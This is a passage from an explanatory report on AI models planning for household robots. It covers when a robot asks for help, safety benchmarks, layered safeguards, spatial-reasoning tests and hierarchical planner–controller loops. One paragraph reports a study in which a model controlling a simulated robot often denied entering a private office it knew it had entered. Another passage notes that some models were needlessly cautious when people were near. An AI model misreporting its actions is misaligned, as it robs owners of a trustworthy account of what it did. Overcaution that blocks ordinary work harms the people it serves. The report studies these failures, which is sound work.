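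6. When the robot is at work, the software keeps every candidate whose probability is at least 1 − q. If exactly one action survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose there are 19 example situations and the owner accepts an error rate of 20%. The position is 20 × 0.8 = 16, so q is the 16th of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.78, the threshold is 1 − 0.78 = 0.22. The robot at the desk now has to deal with the mug, which is empty this time, and then the notes. The probabilities are made up.

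| Candidate for the mug | Probability | Candidate for the notes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take it to the kitchen** | 0.71 | **Stack them on the desk** | 0.41 |
| Put it on the shelf | 0.15 | **Put them in the drawer** | 0.30 |
| Put it in the drawer | 0.06 | **Recycle them** | 0.23 |
| Throw it away | 0.02 | Leave them as they are | 0.04 |
| None of these | 0.06 | None of these | 0.02 |

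For the mug, only one candidate reaches 0.22, so the robot takes the mug to the kitchen. For the notes, three candidates reach 0.22, so the robot asks the owner which one they want. A robot that always took the most likely option would have stacked the notes without asking, even though the model gave that option a probability below 0.5.

If the owner accepts only a 5% error rate, q becomes the highest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.92, the threshold drops to 0.08. "Put it on the shelf" now passes too, so the robot also asks about the mug. For an error rate below 5%, 19 examples are too few to set any threshold, and the robot would have to ask every time.

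The method guarantees that the correct option survives with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This is because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are sorted. In at least 16 of those places the score is no higher than q, so the correct option survives. If the person also answers every question correctly, the robot chooses the right step at least 80% of the time.

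This guarantee is about an average, so the robot could be right about nearly every mug and wrong about most papers and still meet its target. The figure also averages over possible sets of examples, so a robot given an unlucky set can do worse. With 19 examples, the true success rate typically varies by about 9 percentage points around the target, and with 400 by about 2. A step counts as correct if the person who marked the examples thought it was. If that person never considered liquid near laptops, carrying the mug over the keyboard counts as correct. The guarantee also covers only the choice of step, so the robot may still drop the mug.

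The guarantee fails in several ordinary situations. Examples from offices are of little use for calculating a threshold for a child's bedroom. An update to the language model changes its probabilities, so the designers have to calculate the threshold again. A tired owner may also give the wrong answer.

If each step were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, the robot would complete a 10-step task without error in 60% of runs and a 300-step task almost never. Ren, Dixit and colleagues therefore also calibrated on whole plans. They scored each example run by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step, so the guarantee applies to the entire run. This requires complete example runs that resemble the real ones. The lowest probability also tends to be lower in longer runs, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask more questions.

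Mei and colleagues found in 2025 that models can become more overconfident in wrong answers when they reason for longer, so more reasoning does not necessarily help a model know when to ask. A recalibrated KnowNo would keep its guarantee with such a model, but the low probabilities of the correct options would lower the threshold, and the robot would ask more often.

Newer methods also consider the consequences of an action. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents a small guard model for software agents that reviews each proposed tool call and decides whether to execute it, ask a person or refuse. Stored information about the user cannot turn a refusal into permission. The model's reasons for asking include a missing safety-relevant detail, unclear authority and an irreversible effect. By this standard, a robot should ask before recycling the notes even if the model is 99% sure, whereas KnowNo would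 let it go ahead. The approach would suit robots, but it lacks KnowNo's statistical guarantee, so a designer who wants a known error rate still needs labelled examples.

### How well models respect physical limits

Asking or refusing is useful only if the model notices the danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark whose three parts cover injuries in text, physical constraints in images, and accidents in video.

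The injury part contains 319 written scenarios that a model generated from US hospital emergency records. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from a grandmother's case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to alert the grandmother. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of cases on average. They did worse on questions about the proposed action, which matter more to a planner. The top score was 74% for judging how the action would change the risk and 66% for judging the severity of the likely injury afterwards.

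For the constraint part, a model received a picture and a rule about its body, and had to point to the objects it could handle. One rule limited each arm to 10 kilograms, required both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms, and ruled out anything heavier. An answer counted as a violation if any of its points fell on a forbidden object. Over 164 pairs of rules and pictures, violation rates ranged from 38.6% for the best model to 75% for the worst. Rules about the shape and type of the gripper accounted for 26.1% of Claude Opus 4.1's violations, the largest share of any kind of rule.

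Letting models reason for longer reduced violations, especially in small models. Jindal and colleagues then trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 examples to list every object, mark each one as allowed or forbidden, and only then answer. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all, and its reasoning was half as long as before. The researchers found no significant change in how accurately it pointed, which matters because a model could avoid every violation in this test by pointing at nothing.

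The video part used 287 generated clips, each five to ten seconds long, in which a safe situation turns dangerous. The models recognised the risk less accurately than in text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. They also had to name the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of clips. These results probably overstate how well the models would prevent injuries in practice, because they could examine the whole clip, including the accident, before answering, whereas a robot has to act before the accident happens.

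These models date from September 2025, and later ones do much better on similar tests. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLM for directing robots. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, published the safety results as a chart, and Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, set out the figures:

| Model | Safety instruction following | Human proximity (1 metre) |
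|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6, which had come out only in April, was built for robots but did far worse than both general-purpose models, so a robotics label is no evidence that a model respects limits. Google ran these tests on its own product and describes them only briefly in its posts. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), also rules out safety-critical uses such as healthcare and transport. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer* (2026) reports that the company has since introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5.

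Google DeepMind introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, together with ER 2. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it tests whether a model directing a VLA refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person to step in when it is uncertain. These abilities cover much of what "tidy the desk" requires. Google's launch posts give no ASIMOV-Agentic scores and refer readers to a separate safety technical report. High scores for following safety instructions don't show that a model can handle "tidy the desk", because it can respect a written weight limit and still fail to ask about the notes.

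Models may also act less well than their answers to questions suggest. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved safely. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and the models often failed to understand their surroundings. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rates do not predict how often such failures would happen in a home.

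In 62 of 100 runs in the same study, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. An owner who wants to know whether the robot kept to its limits should therefore check a separate log of its movements as well as asking the robot.

### Layers of safeguards

No single safeguard is reliable enough, so designers combine several. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If three independent safeguards each miss one hazard in ten, only one hazard in a thousand gets past all three. But safeguards are seldom independent. If two of them rely on the same blurred image and miss the same hazards, about one in a hundred gets through.

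The model's own judgement is the most flexible layer, because it can recognise dangers that nobody listed in advance, but it is unreliable. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models on 92 simulated and 13 real tasks, such as moving a cup to a coaster on the far side of a laptop. Harm rates, which include potential harm such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. In one run Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and in another GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip.

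The next layer checks each proposed action against explicit rules before the robot moves. The simplest version is ordinary code, like the movement limits that Leet and colleagues used. Such code is fast and predictable, but it can only test what the software measures.

In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), the robot's tools reported the height of the gripper's tip, and a gate accepted new safety facts only if they cited a tool's reading. But the rear of one finger sat 12 millimetres below the tip. In six episodes the agent brought the tip to 12 millimetres above the table, leaving the finger a fraction of a millimetre of clearance, and the finger touched the table as the gripper closed. This part of the gripper accounted for all seven unsafe episodes across the tests. The agent could not have learned from its readings to avoid the contact, and the gate would have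 rejected a correct warning about it.

Other checks use a second model to interpret rules that code cannot express. Zhu and colleagues wrote a safety policy in plain language and placed three gates around the planner. The task gate compares the instruction with the current camera images and can end the task. The action gate reviews each proposed step. The commit gate reviews operations the robot cannot undo, such as pouring or opening the gripper. At each gate, a fast decision model gives a safety score between 0 and 1. The software blocks anything at or below a set threshold, and the planner must then propose something else.

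The gates reduced harm for all six models, and four of the models caused none on the real robot. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there were only 13 real tasks. If each task ran once, a model that causes harm in 20% of tasks would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of causing none. The planner and the gates also use the same policy and camera images, so a danger missing from both the policy and the images can pass every gate.

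The last layer consists of conventional limits on force, speed and distance. These work without any understanding of the task. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends them underneath a VLA, together with a reasoning model above it. Distance limits depend on reaction time. A rough rule for the distance at which a robot must start to react to an approaching person is

distance = (speed of person + speed of robot) × (reaction time + stopping time)

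If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that is moving towards them at 0.4, the gap closes at 2.0 metres per second. If the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, a laser scanner that reacts in 0.1 seconds must detect the person at least 2.0 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.8 metres away. The streaming version of Gemini Robotics ER 2 accepts one image per second, according to Utomo. If it takes half a second to answer, the reaction time can reach 1.5 seconds, and the distance grows to 3.6 metres. Hansen and Xu report that the model halted a humanoid when someone came near, but at these speeds a robot that relied on the model alone would need several metres of free space. A separate sensor needs little enough space to do the same job in a small kitchen.

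Force and distance limits don't prevent dangers that depend on what an object is. For example, a robot can lower a phone gently into water without breaking any of them. The standards Eide and Holt list, ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for personal care robots, cover matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, but they also don't address whether a robot should decline a request. Distance rules can also be given to the model as text. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests models controlling a humanoid this way, but a rule that exists only as text may lose its influence during a long run.

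### The cost of too much caution

Zhu and colleagues report a safe success rate as well as a harm rate, because a robot that never moves has a harm rate of zero. The safe success rate is the share of runs in which the robot caused no harm and did what it should have done. A robot that refused every instruction would still score 32%, because refusing is the right response in 29 of the 92 simulated tasks. *Look Before You Jump In* counts a refusal as safe only if the agent declined because of the danger.

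Zhu and colleagues found that some models became overly cautious when people were near the real robot, although they carried on smoothly in similar simulated scenes. This would be a serious defect in a home, where people are usually nearby.

A guard has to identify which actions make a hazard dangerous. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plant with a power strip below it. Watering the plant is risky, but moving the power strip away is safe and even helpful. On the paper's test of 329 images with proposed actions, an open model with 235 billion parameters was only 49.5% accurate at judging whether there was a risk, which is about chance. Choi and colleagues trained much smaller guards, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, on pairs in which either the hazard or the action changes. These did about as well as leading commercial models and raised far fewer false alarms.

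Even rare false alarms add up. If a guard wrongly blocks 2% of safe steps, a task with 30 subgoals has a 45% chance of at least one needless interruption, and a robot that makes 750 small decisions would be interrupted about 15 times on average. Checks also take time. When Zhu and colleagues used the general-purpose model GPT-6 Luna as a guard, each check took about 20 seconds and a task needed ten or more checks, adding over three minutes, so they switched to faster decision models.

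Questions take the owner's attention as well as time. Someone who must answer one every minute will probably start approving things without looking, and KnowNo's guarantee holds only if the answers are right.

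## Understanding the scene: what vision adds to language

A robot can respect a limit only if it recognises what the limit applies to. For example, it cannot follow the instruction "Leave the laptop alone" if it mistakes the laptop for a tray. Situational understanding means knowing what is present, where it is, what is happening and what the robot can do about it now. A text-only planner depends on other software for all of this, whereas a vision-language model can interpret camera images directly.

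### How a picture enters a language model

A language model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for words or parts of words. A VLM puts a picture into the same form in three steps. Software cuts the image into small square patches. A vision encoder, which is a network trained on images, turns the patches into vectors that describe their contents. A projector then converts these into vectors of the size the language model uses. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, write the process as

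F = Project(VisionEncoder(I))

where I is the image and F is a table of numbers. Each row of F is one visual token, the counterpart of a word. The language model processes these rows together with the instruction, so "the mug by the sink" can draw on the patches that show the mug.

An image 448 pixels square, divided into patches 14 pixels square, has 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. A mug 42 pixels wide and 56 high covers about 12 of them, and a chip in its rim may take up a fraction of one, so small details are easy to lose.

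Processing pictures also takes a lot of computation. *ME-VLM* (2026), which describes a robot model from the car maker Li Auto, notes that visual tokens far outnumber text tokens. To run the smaller version on a car chip, the developers dropped the tokens most similar to ones already kept, which cut the total from 4,096 to 3,328. Together with lower numerical precision and changes to suit the hardware, this shortened initial processing from 400 to 188 milliseconds. With those tokens removed, the model kept 96.7% of its score.

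An ordinary photograph contains no direct measurement of distance. If a camera has a focal length of f pixels, an object of width W at distance Z appears with a width of

w = f × W / Z

A mug 8 centimetres wide and half a metre away looks as wide as a 32-centimetre pot two metres away. The model has to recognise the mug and use the usual size of mugs to estimate its distance.

### What a list of objects leaves out

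A planner without a picture might receive a list from an object detector, such as "mug, mug, kettle, towel, pan", perhaps with coordinates. A program can check such a list, and the coordinates may be accurate to a few millimetres. But somebody has to decide what to include before knowing the task, and most lists leave out whether a mug is full, which way its handle points and where there is room to put it down.

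*Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its first Gemini Robotics models, gives examples of what a VLM can find on request. Gemini 2.0 Flash pointed to the handle of a spoon, to an empty area of table left of a pan, and to the spot where a ninth can would continue a grid of eight. When the researchers asked it to find a spill and something to clean it up with, it marked the spill and a towel. A text planner could also have suggested a towel, but only if the list it was given had mentioned the spill.

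### Six kinds of understanding in one kitchen

Suppose someone tells a robot to "put the mugs in the dishwasher", and two white mugs are standing on the counter.

| Kind of understanding | What the robot notices | How its decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects and their state | The right mug is half full | It empties the mug into the sink first |
| Pointing | The right mug's handle faces the wall | It sends the controller a point on the rim |
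| Judging spatial relations and reach | A pan blocks the arm's path to the right mug | It moves the pan first |
| Matching views | The mug in the wrist camera is the left one in the overhead view | It moves the arm across before grasping |
| Following events in video | Someone has just taken a clean plate out of the dishwasher | It asks before putting dirty mugs in |
| Inferring intentions | Someone drops a tea bag into the left mug | It leaves that mug on the counter |

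A single photograph may be enough for the first three. Matching views takes at least two images, and the plate matters only if the robot remembers an event that is no longer visible. The tea bag is the hardest case, because the robot has to work out what the person plans to do next.

### Points, boxes, paths and readings

The sentence "The mug is by the sink" does not specify where a robot arm should move. Google DeepMind's embodied reasoning (ER) models Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (September 2025) and ER 1.6 (April 2026), the predecessors of ER 2, produce more usable outputs.

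Byrne and Xia (2025), in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, asked the model to point to several things in a photograph of a kitchen. It answers with coordinates from 0 to 1,000, the vertical one first. A point on a mug might look like this:

```
{"point": [600, 350], "label": "mug"}
```

In an image 640 pixels wide and 480 high, this is column 224 and row 288. The robot still needs a distance, which a depth camera can supply. If the surface at that pixel is 0.8 metres away, the focal length is 600 pixels and the centre of the image is at column 320 and row 240, then

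sideways = (224 − 320) × 0.8 / 600 = −0.128 metres

down = (288 − 240) × 0.8 / 600 = 0.064 metres

The point on the mug is 80 centimetres ahead of the camera, 12.8 to the left and 6.4 below its centre line, and ordinary software can plan a movement to it. An error of ten pixels would shift the target by 13 millimetres, enough to miss a handle. If the point fell just outside the mug's outline, the depth camera would measure the wall behind the mug, and the target could be half a metre too far away.

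A box gives the top, left, bottom and right edges of a region, such as the place in a coffee maker where the mug should stand. A path is a series of points. Byrne and Xia asked for eight points showing how the handle of the coffee maker's lid should move to close the lid. This path is harder to turn into a movement because most of it runs through empty air, where a depth camera measures only the background. Other software has to work out the arc, for example from the position of the hinge. The model can also describe video as a list of events with start and end times, as it did for a video of two robot arms putting away a marker and two pens.

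A model must also avoid pointing to objects that are not there. Byrne and Xia included a unicorn among the items they requested and told the model to include only objects that were present. That instruction does not always help. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) shows a picture of tools in which ER 1.5 pointed to a nonexistent wheelbarrow and missed the scissors. ER 1.6 found the scissors, two hammers and six pairs of pliers, and did not point to a wheelbarrow. This is one picture, chosen by the developer, so it does not give an error rate.

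Reading instruments combines several of these skills. Boston Dynamics, a robot maker, uses its four-legged Spot to photograph gauges in industrial plants. In an example from *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on that generation, a needle rests on the first of two small marks between 50 and 80 degrees Fahrenheit. The marks divide the interval into thirds, so the reading is

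50 + 1/3 × (80 − 50) = 60

ER 1.6 can zoom in on the dial, point to the needle and the marks, and run code to calculate the proportion. In Google's test, ER 1.5 read 23% of instruments correctly. ER 1.6 read 86% without zooming and code and 93% with them, so most of the improvement came from the model. The tools halved the remaining errors. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 also reads rulers, digital displays and liquid thermometers.

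Pointing and answering questions are partly separate skills. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* compares models on four pointing tests and eleven question-answering tests. ER 1.5 averaged 52.6 on pointing, against 30.8 for GPT-5, but GPT-5 did better on question answering, with 71.4 against 66.5. Parada (2025) announced in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* that ER 1.5 had the highest combined score. It led GPT-5 by 2.2 points when all fifteen tests counted equally and by 8.5 when pointing made up half the score. The second weighting may be reasonable for a robot that needs coordinates.

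The same report compared planners on real robots. Wrong plans or instructions caused failures in 25.5% of cases when the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash was the planner for Google's VLA, and in 9% when ER 1.5 was.

### The main tests

*Gemini Robotics* introduces ERQA, a benchmark of 400 hand-labelled multiple-choice questions on spatial relations, actions, trajectories, object states and similar topics. In one, the model must choose which of four coloured paths a zip should follow to start closing a suitcase. About 28% of the questions include more than one image. None of the named categories covers what a person intends to do, so a high score would not show that a robot would leave alone the mug with the tea bag in it.

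*Thinking in Space* (2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of over 5,000 questions about 288 videos filmed while moving through indoor spaces. The questions cover distances, room sizes, directions, routes and the order in which things appear. Some answers are numbers, which the benchmark scores by mean relative accuracy. This is the share of ten error tolerances, from 50% down to 5% in equal steps, that the answer meets. If a table is 4 metres from the door and the model's estimate is 3.5 metres, the error is 12.5%. That is within eight of the ten tolerances, so the answer scores 0.8.

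MindCube shows a model a scene from several positions and tests whether it can work out where things are from another viewpoint. It has about 21,000 questions, but many researchers use a balanced subset of 1,050. OpenEQA consists of open-ended questions about recordings of real buildings, and a language model grades the answers.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, compared models with people on eight tests, including VSI-Bench and MindCube. They corrected the scores for lucky guesses:

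adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On MindCube, people scored 91.9, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39.5. These scores are adjusted for guessing, which gets roughly a third of the answers right, so the human score corresponds to an ordinary accuracy of about 95%.

The table gives uncorrected scores. The 2025 column shows the best result in Google's September 2025 comparison, and the 2026 column shows the best result in *ME-VLM*.

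| Test | People | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA | – | 59.0 (GPT-5) | 60.8 (Hy-Embodied) |
| VSI-Bench | 79 | 52.9 (GPT-5) | 74.9 (RynnBrain 1.1) |
| MindCube | about 95 | 59.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 91.1 (ME-VLM) |
| OpenEQA | about 87 | 64.4 (GPT-5) | – |

The leaders in the last column are open models trained specifically for robots, so the two columns do not cover the same kind of model. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 had the best ERQA score in Google's own comparison in July 2026.

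Specialised models have approached human scores on MindCube and VSI-Bench, but scores on ERQA have barely improved. RynnBrain 1.1 scored 86.9 on MindCube but only 47.5 on ERQA. In *ABot-ER* (2026), the model with the highest VSI-Bench score, 71.6, scored 44.0 on ERQA. One likely explanation is that developers train on questions similar to those in the tests. *SpatialDuet* (2026) excludes a rival's score of 91.2% on another spatial test from its comparison because the rival's training data followed templates similar to the test's.

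The human average of 79 on VSI-Bench is misleading. People scored 94 to 100% on questions about layout and the order of events, but were much worse at estimating sizes and distances numerically. A model can approach 79 by making better estimates than people while still confusing left and right. On the multiple-choice questions alone, Cai and colleagues found an adjusted score of 95.1 for people and 36.3 for GPT-5.

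Better software around a model can improve its performance without further training. *SpatialBrain* (2026) describes an agent framework that learns from its earlier attempts and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's MindCube score by 20.4 points. The average gain over five tests was only about 5 points, and the model got worse at some kinds of question, including distance and counting on one test.

A model can answer questions well and still act poorly. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) tested models on 220 interactive tasks that also included questions. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered similar shares of the questions correctly (59.6% and 55.9%), but Gemini completed 72.3% of the tasks and Haiku 5%. People completed more tasks than any model.

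### Seeing the picture or guessing from the words

A correct answer does not prove that the model used the image. Suppose a model is asked how tall the fridge in a video is. Without seeing the video, it can answer 175 centimetres, because most fridges are about that tall. If the real height is 180, the error is under 3% and the answer gets full marks on VSI-Bench. It is harder to guess which side of the fridge the door is on.

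Testing models with and without images shows how much vision adds. On OpenEQA, which Majumdar and colleagues introduced in 2024, GPT-4 scored about 34 out of 100 from the questions alone. Adding a written description of the objects and their positions raised this only to about 37, while GPT-4V, which could see frames from a recording of the scene, reached about 50. People scored about 87. Images helped much more than the written description, but general knowledge accounted for a large part of the model's score.

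*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested vision in another way, by changing only how the same information looked. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini had to copy out fifteen grids of 15 by 15 cells. They got 84 to 91% of cells right when text symbols marked the filled and empty cells, but 60 to 73% when the filled cells were plain black squares.

The second result overstates the models' ability, because between 58 and 89% of the cells in each grid were empty and a model could get a similar score by calling every cell empty. F1, a stricter measure, combines the share of filled cells that the model found with the share of its "filled" answers that were right. F1 scores were only between 29 and 39%. The study suggests that these models depend heavily on reading text, which would help much more with a numbered gauge than with a cluttered counter. The grids are an artificial task, though,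 and newer models may do better.

On robots, the value of extra images also seems to depend on the model, as the opposite results in CaP-X and JustRUA suggest.

### Distance, position and hidden objects

Current models are good at judging which of two things is nearer but poor at estimating distances. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) tested models with 500 questions about 20 scenes. GPT-6 Astra got over 90% right on depth, height and relative position, but only 50% on translation (movement from one place to another) and 27% on distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much older model, scored slightly higher overall, with 74.2% against 71.8%. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had the smallest average depth error of ten models, about 0.3 metres, while Gemini 4 Argon's was more than 0.9 metres. Both errors are far too large for grasping a mug, so the distance should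 come from a sensor.

A moving robot also has to keep track of where it is, which the models in Anthropic's navigation tests often failed to do. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) tests this over long routes in a virtual world made of blocks. GPT-6 Astra reached its goal in 85.6% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 73.9%, but five of the eight models failed more than half the tasks. All eight did worse indoors, although the indoor routes also differed in other ways. Even when Astra succeeded, its routes were inefficient. The shortest possible route was on average about 63% as long as the one it took.

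Part of the problem is memory, because a standard VLM processes each moment in isolation, as Tang and colleagues point out. If the robot turns from the counter to the dishwasher, the mugs leave its view, and the model has no information about them unless the software supplies earlier images or notes. Even with several images, the model has to infer how the viewpoints fit together. Cai and colleagues found this perspective-taking to be among the models' weakest abilities, along with reconstructing an object's full shape from a few views and reasoning about folding or assembly.

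Hidden objects are a separate difficulty. *SpatialMosaic* (2025) includes questions about partly hidden objects in views that overlap very little, and notes that VSI-Bench does not focus on such cases. A high VSI-Bench score is therefore weak evidence that a robot will notice a wine glass behind a cereal box. In a real kitchen the robot could move its camera to look behind the box, but a test with fixed images cannot show whether it would.

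### The dispute over physical understanding

Some researchers think these failures all occur because models trained mainly on text and web images have no adequate model of the physical world. Tang and colleagues say that a standard VLM has a "flat" perception of the world and no intrinsic understanding of three-dimensional geometry. Cai and colleagues found cases in GPT-5's written reasoning where its overall strategy was sound but it still went wrong, apparently because it lacked basic spatial representations. *ME-VLM* argues that a model can learn planning and tool use from experience with software and web pages, but has to learn about space, forces and the effects of actions separately.

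Experiments that give models geometric information offer this view some support. Tang and colleagues gave a VLM a memory of its route and extra inputs from a network that estimates three-dimensional structure, and report gains of 3 to 6% on VSI-Bench and a navigation test. In *SpatialMosaic*, a small model with a similar geometry network beat one almost ten times its size by 18.7% on VSI-Bench. The small model should not have had this advantage if the larger one had already extracted the same geometry from the images.

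The best evidence that general-purpose models have some usable representation of space is how well they can now handle objects. In *ManipScope* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 185 of 240 trials of tasks such as putting a phone to the right of a laptop, which would be hard to do without such a representation. Training a model specifically for robots does not guarantee better understanding. *ACE-Brain-0.7* (2026) compares models on six tests of reasoning about physical tasks, and all the earlier open models built for robots averaged below Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model. The paper's own model scored highest, with 76.5 against 73.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 72.7 for GPT-6 Astra. It started from a model a third the size of Qwen3.5-27B, so the right training can still make up for a large difference in size.

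General-purpose models also have gaps. GPT-6 Astra failed all five attempts to lift a pot onto a pad in *ManipScope*. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gave it example runs to learn from, and it succeeded in 39 of 40 trials at each of the two easier levels but in 31 of 40 when the spatial arrangement varied. Scores on question-answering tests have not always risen with practical ability. On Cosmos-Reason1, a test of physical reasoning, GPT-5 scored 79.4 in Google's 2025 comparison and GPT-6 Astra scored 77.5 in *ACE-Brain-0.7*, though the set-ups may have differed.

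The two sides partly mean different things by a physical model. One meaning is knowing that a mug can hold coffee and that a pan is in the way, and the strongest models have a good deal of this knowledge. The other is an accurate internal map with distances, which the evidence suggests they lack. Depth images helped GPT-6 Astra in JustRUA, but they were derived from camera pictures it already had, so Astra had not been able to extract the depth information unaided.

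## Planning subgoals and handing them to a controller

After interpreting the instruction and the scene, the model chooses what the robot should do next and describes it in words the controller can follow. A hierarchical agent does this many times during a task, and the rules for passing control between the model and the controller can matter more than the size of the model.

### The control loop

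Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, a Google DeepMind study, show that hierarchical agents that look quite different all fit the same loop:

1. The cameras photograph the scene.
2. Software may add a description in words, such as "the banana is on the table and both grippers are empty".
3. The memory module adds the new observation to the record of the run and may drop or summarise older entries.
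4. The planner, a VLM, reads the person's instruction, the record and the description, and writes one subgoal.
5. The controller, a VLA, turns the subgoal and the latest images into movements.
6. After each movement, the software tests a termination condition, such as a timer or a check for success. The controller carries on until the condition holds, and then the loop returns to step 1.

Hu and colleagues adapted this from the options framework, a 1999 idea in reinforcement learning in which an agent commits to a course of action until a stopping condition ends it.

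In one of their simulated tasks, a two-armed robot faces a table with a banana, a red mug, a pen, a bowl, a plate and a white container. The instruction is "Put the banana in the bowl and the mug on the plate". An invented run with an eight-second timer might go like this:

| Time | Description given to the planner | Subgoal | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Banana and mug on the table, grippers empty | Put the banana in the bowl | Drops the banana beside the bowl |
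| 8 s | Banana on the table next to the bowl | Pick up the banana and put it in the bowl | Gets it into the bowl |
| 16 s | Banana in the bowl, mug on the table | Put the red mug on the plate | Sets the mug on the plate |
| 24 s | Banana in the bowl, mug on the plate | None, because the task is done | Stops |

The controller sends 50 commands a second, so each eight-second subgoal covers 400 commands, and at most 15 subgoals fit within the study's two-minute limit. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) calculates that a five-minute task at the same rate has 15,000 control steps. At eight seconds per subgoal, that task would have only about 38 subgoals.

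The planner receives the original instruction on every pass, but the controller in this design receives only the subgoal. If the owner said "don't touch the laptop", that limit affects the arm only if the planner repeats it in the subgoal or chooses subgoals that keep the arm away from the laptop.

### The loop as a formula

Hu and colleagues write the whole agent as a single policy, which gives the probability of each movement. They use an integral, but a sum expresses the same idea:

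π(a | o₁…oₜ, I) = Σₗ π_VLA(a | oₜ, l) × π_VLM(l | mₜ, I)

where mₜ = mem(φ(o₁), …, φ(oₜ))

- a is a movement, and I is the person's instruction.
- o₁…oₜ are the observations from the start of the run up to the present moment, t.
- φ is the description step and mem is the memory step. Together they produce mₜ, the record that the planner reads.
- l is a subgoal, and Σₗ means adding up over every subgoal the planner might write.
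- π_VLM(l | mₜ, I) is the probability that the planner writes subgoal l.
- π_VLA(a | oₜ, l) is the probability that the controller makes movement a when it sees oₜ and has been told l.

The formula averages the controller's behaviour over the possible subgoals and gives more weight to the likelier ones. For example, these made-up figures give the chance that the robot's next movement is to reach for the banana:

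| Subgoal | Planner writes it | Controller then reaches for the banana | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the banana in the bowl | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.720 |
| Put the mug on the plate | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Put the banana on the plate | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.780 |

The robot reaches for the banana 78% of the time. In about 6% of those cases (0.045 out of 0.780), it is following a wrong subgoal, but someone watching the arm could not yet tell. In an actual run, the planner picks one subgoal and keeps it until the termination condition is met, so a wrong choice affects hundreds of movements.

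The formula also shows when a planner is useless. If the controller does the same thing whatever the subgoal l, π_VLA does not depend on l. The planner's probabilities then sum to 1 and drop out, leaving only π_VLA. Researchers call a controller steerable if its behaviour changes with the wording of the command.

### Hierarchies against a flat VLA

Hu and colleagues compared a flat VLA with two hierarchies built on the same VLA. The naive hierarchy added a planner that saw only raw images, had no memory, wrote no reasoning before answering and took back control on a timer. The best hierarchy combined the settings that had worked best in separate tests.

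The researchers ran five tasks in each of three categories, with 200 trials per task. Short tasks, such as putting a lime in a bowl, resembled the runs the VLA had trained on. Long tasks chained several short ones together, such as putting three cubes into one cup. Reasoning tasks described objects indirectly, for example as "the sourest fruit".

| Agent | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks | Fruits placed by a real robot |
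|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hierarchy | 78% | 67% | 81% | 12 of 15 |
| Naive hierarchy | 70% | 41% | 66% | 9 of 15 |
| Flat VLA | 70% | 25% | 51% | 3 of 15 |

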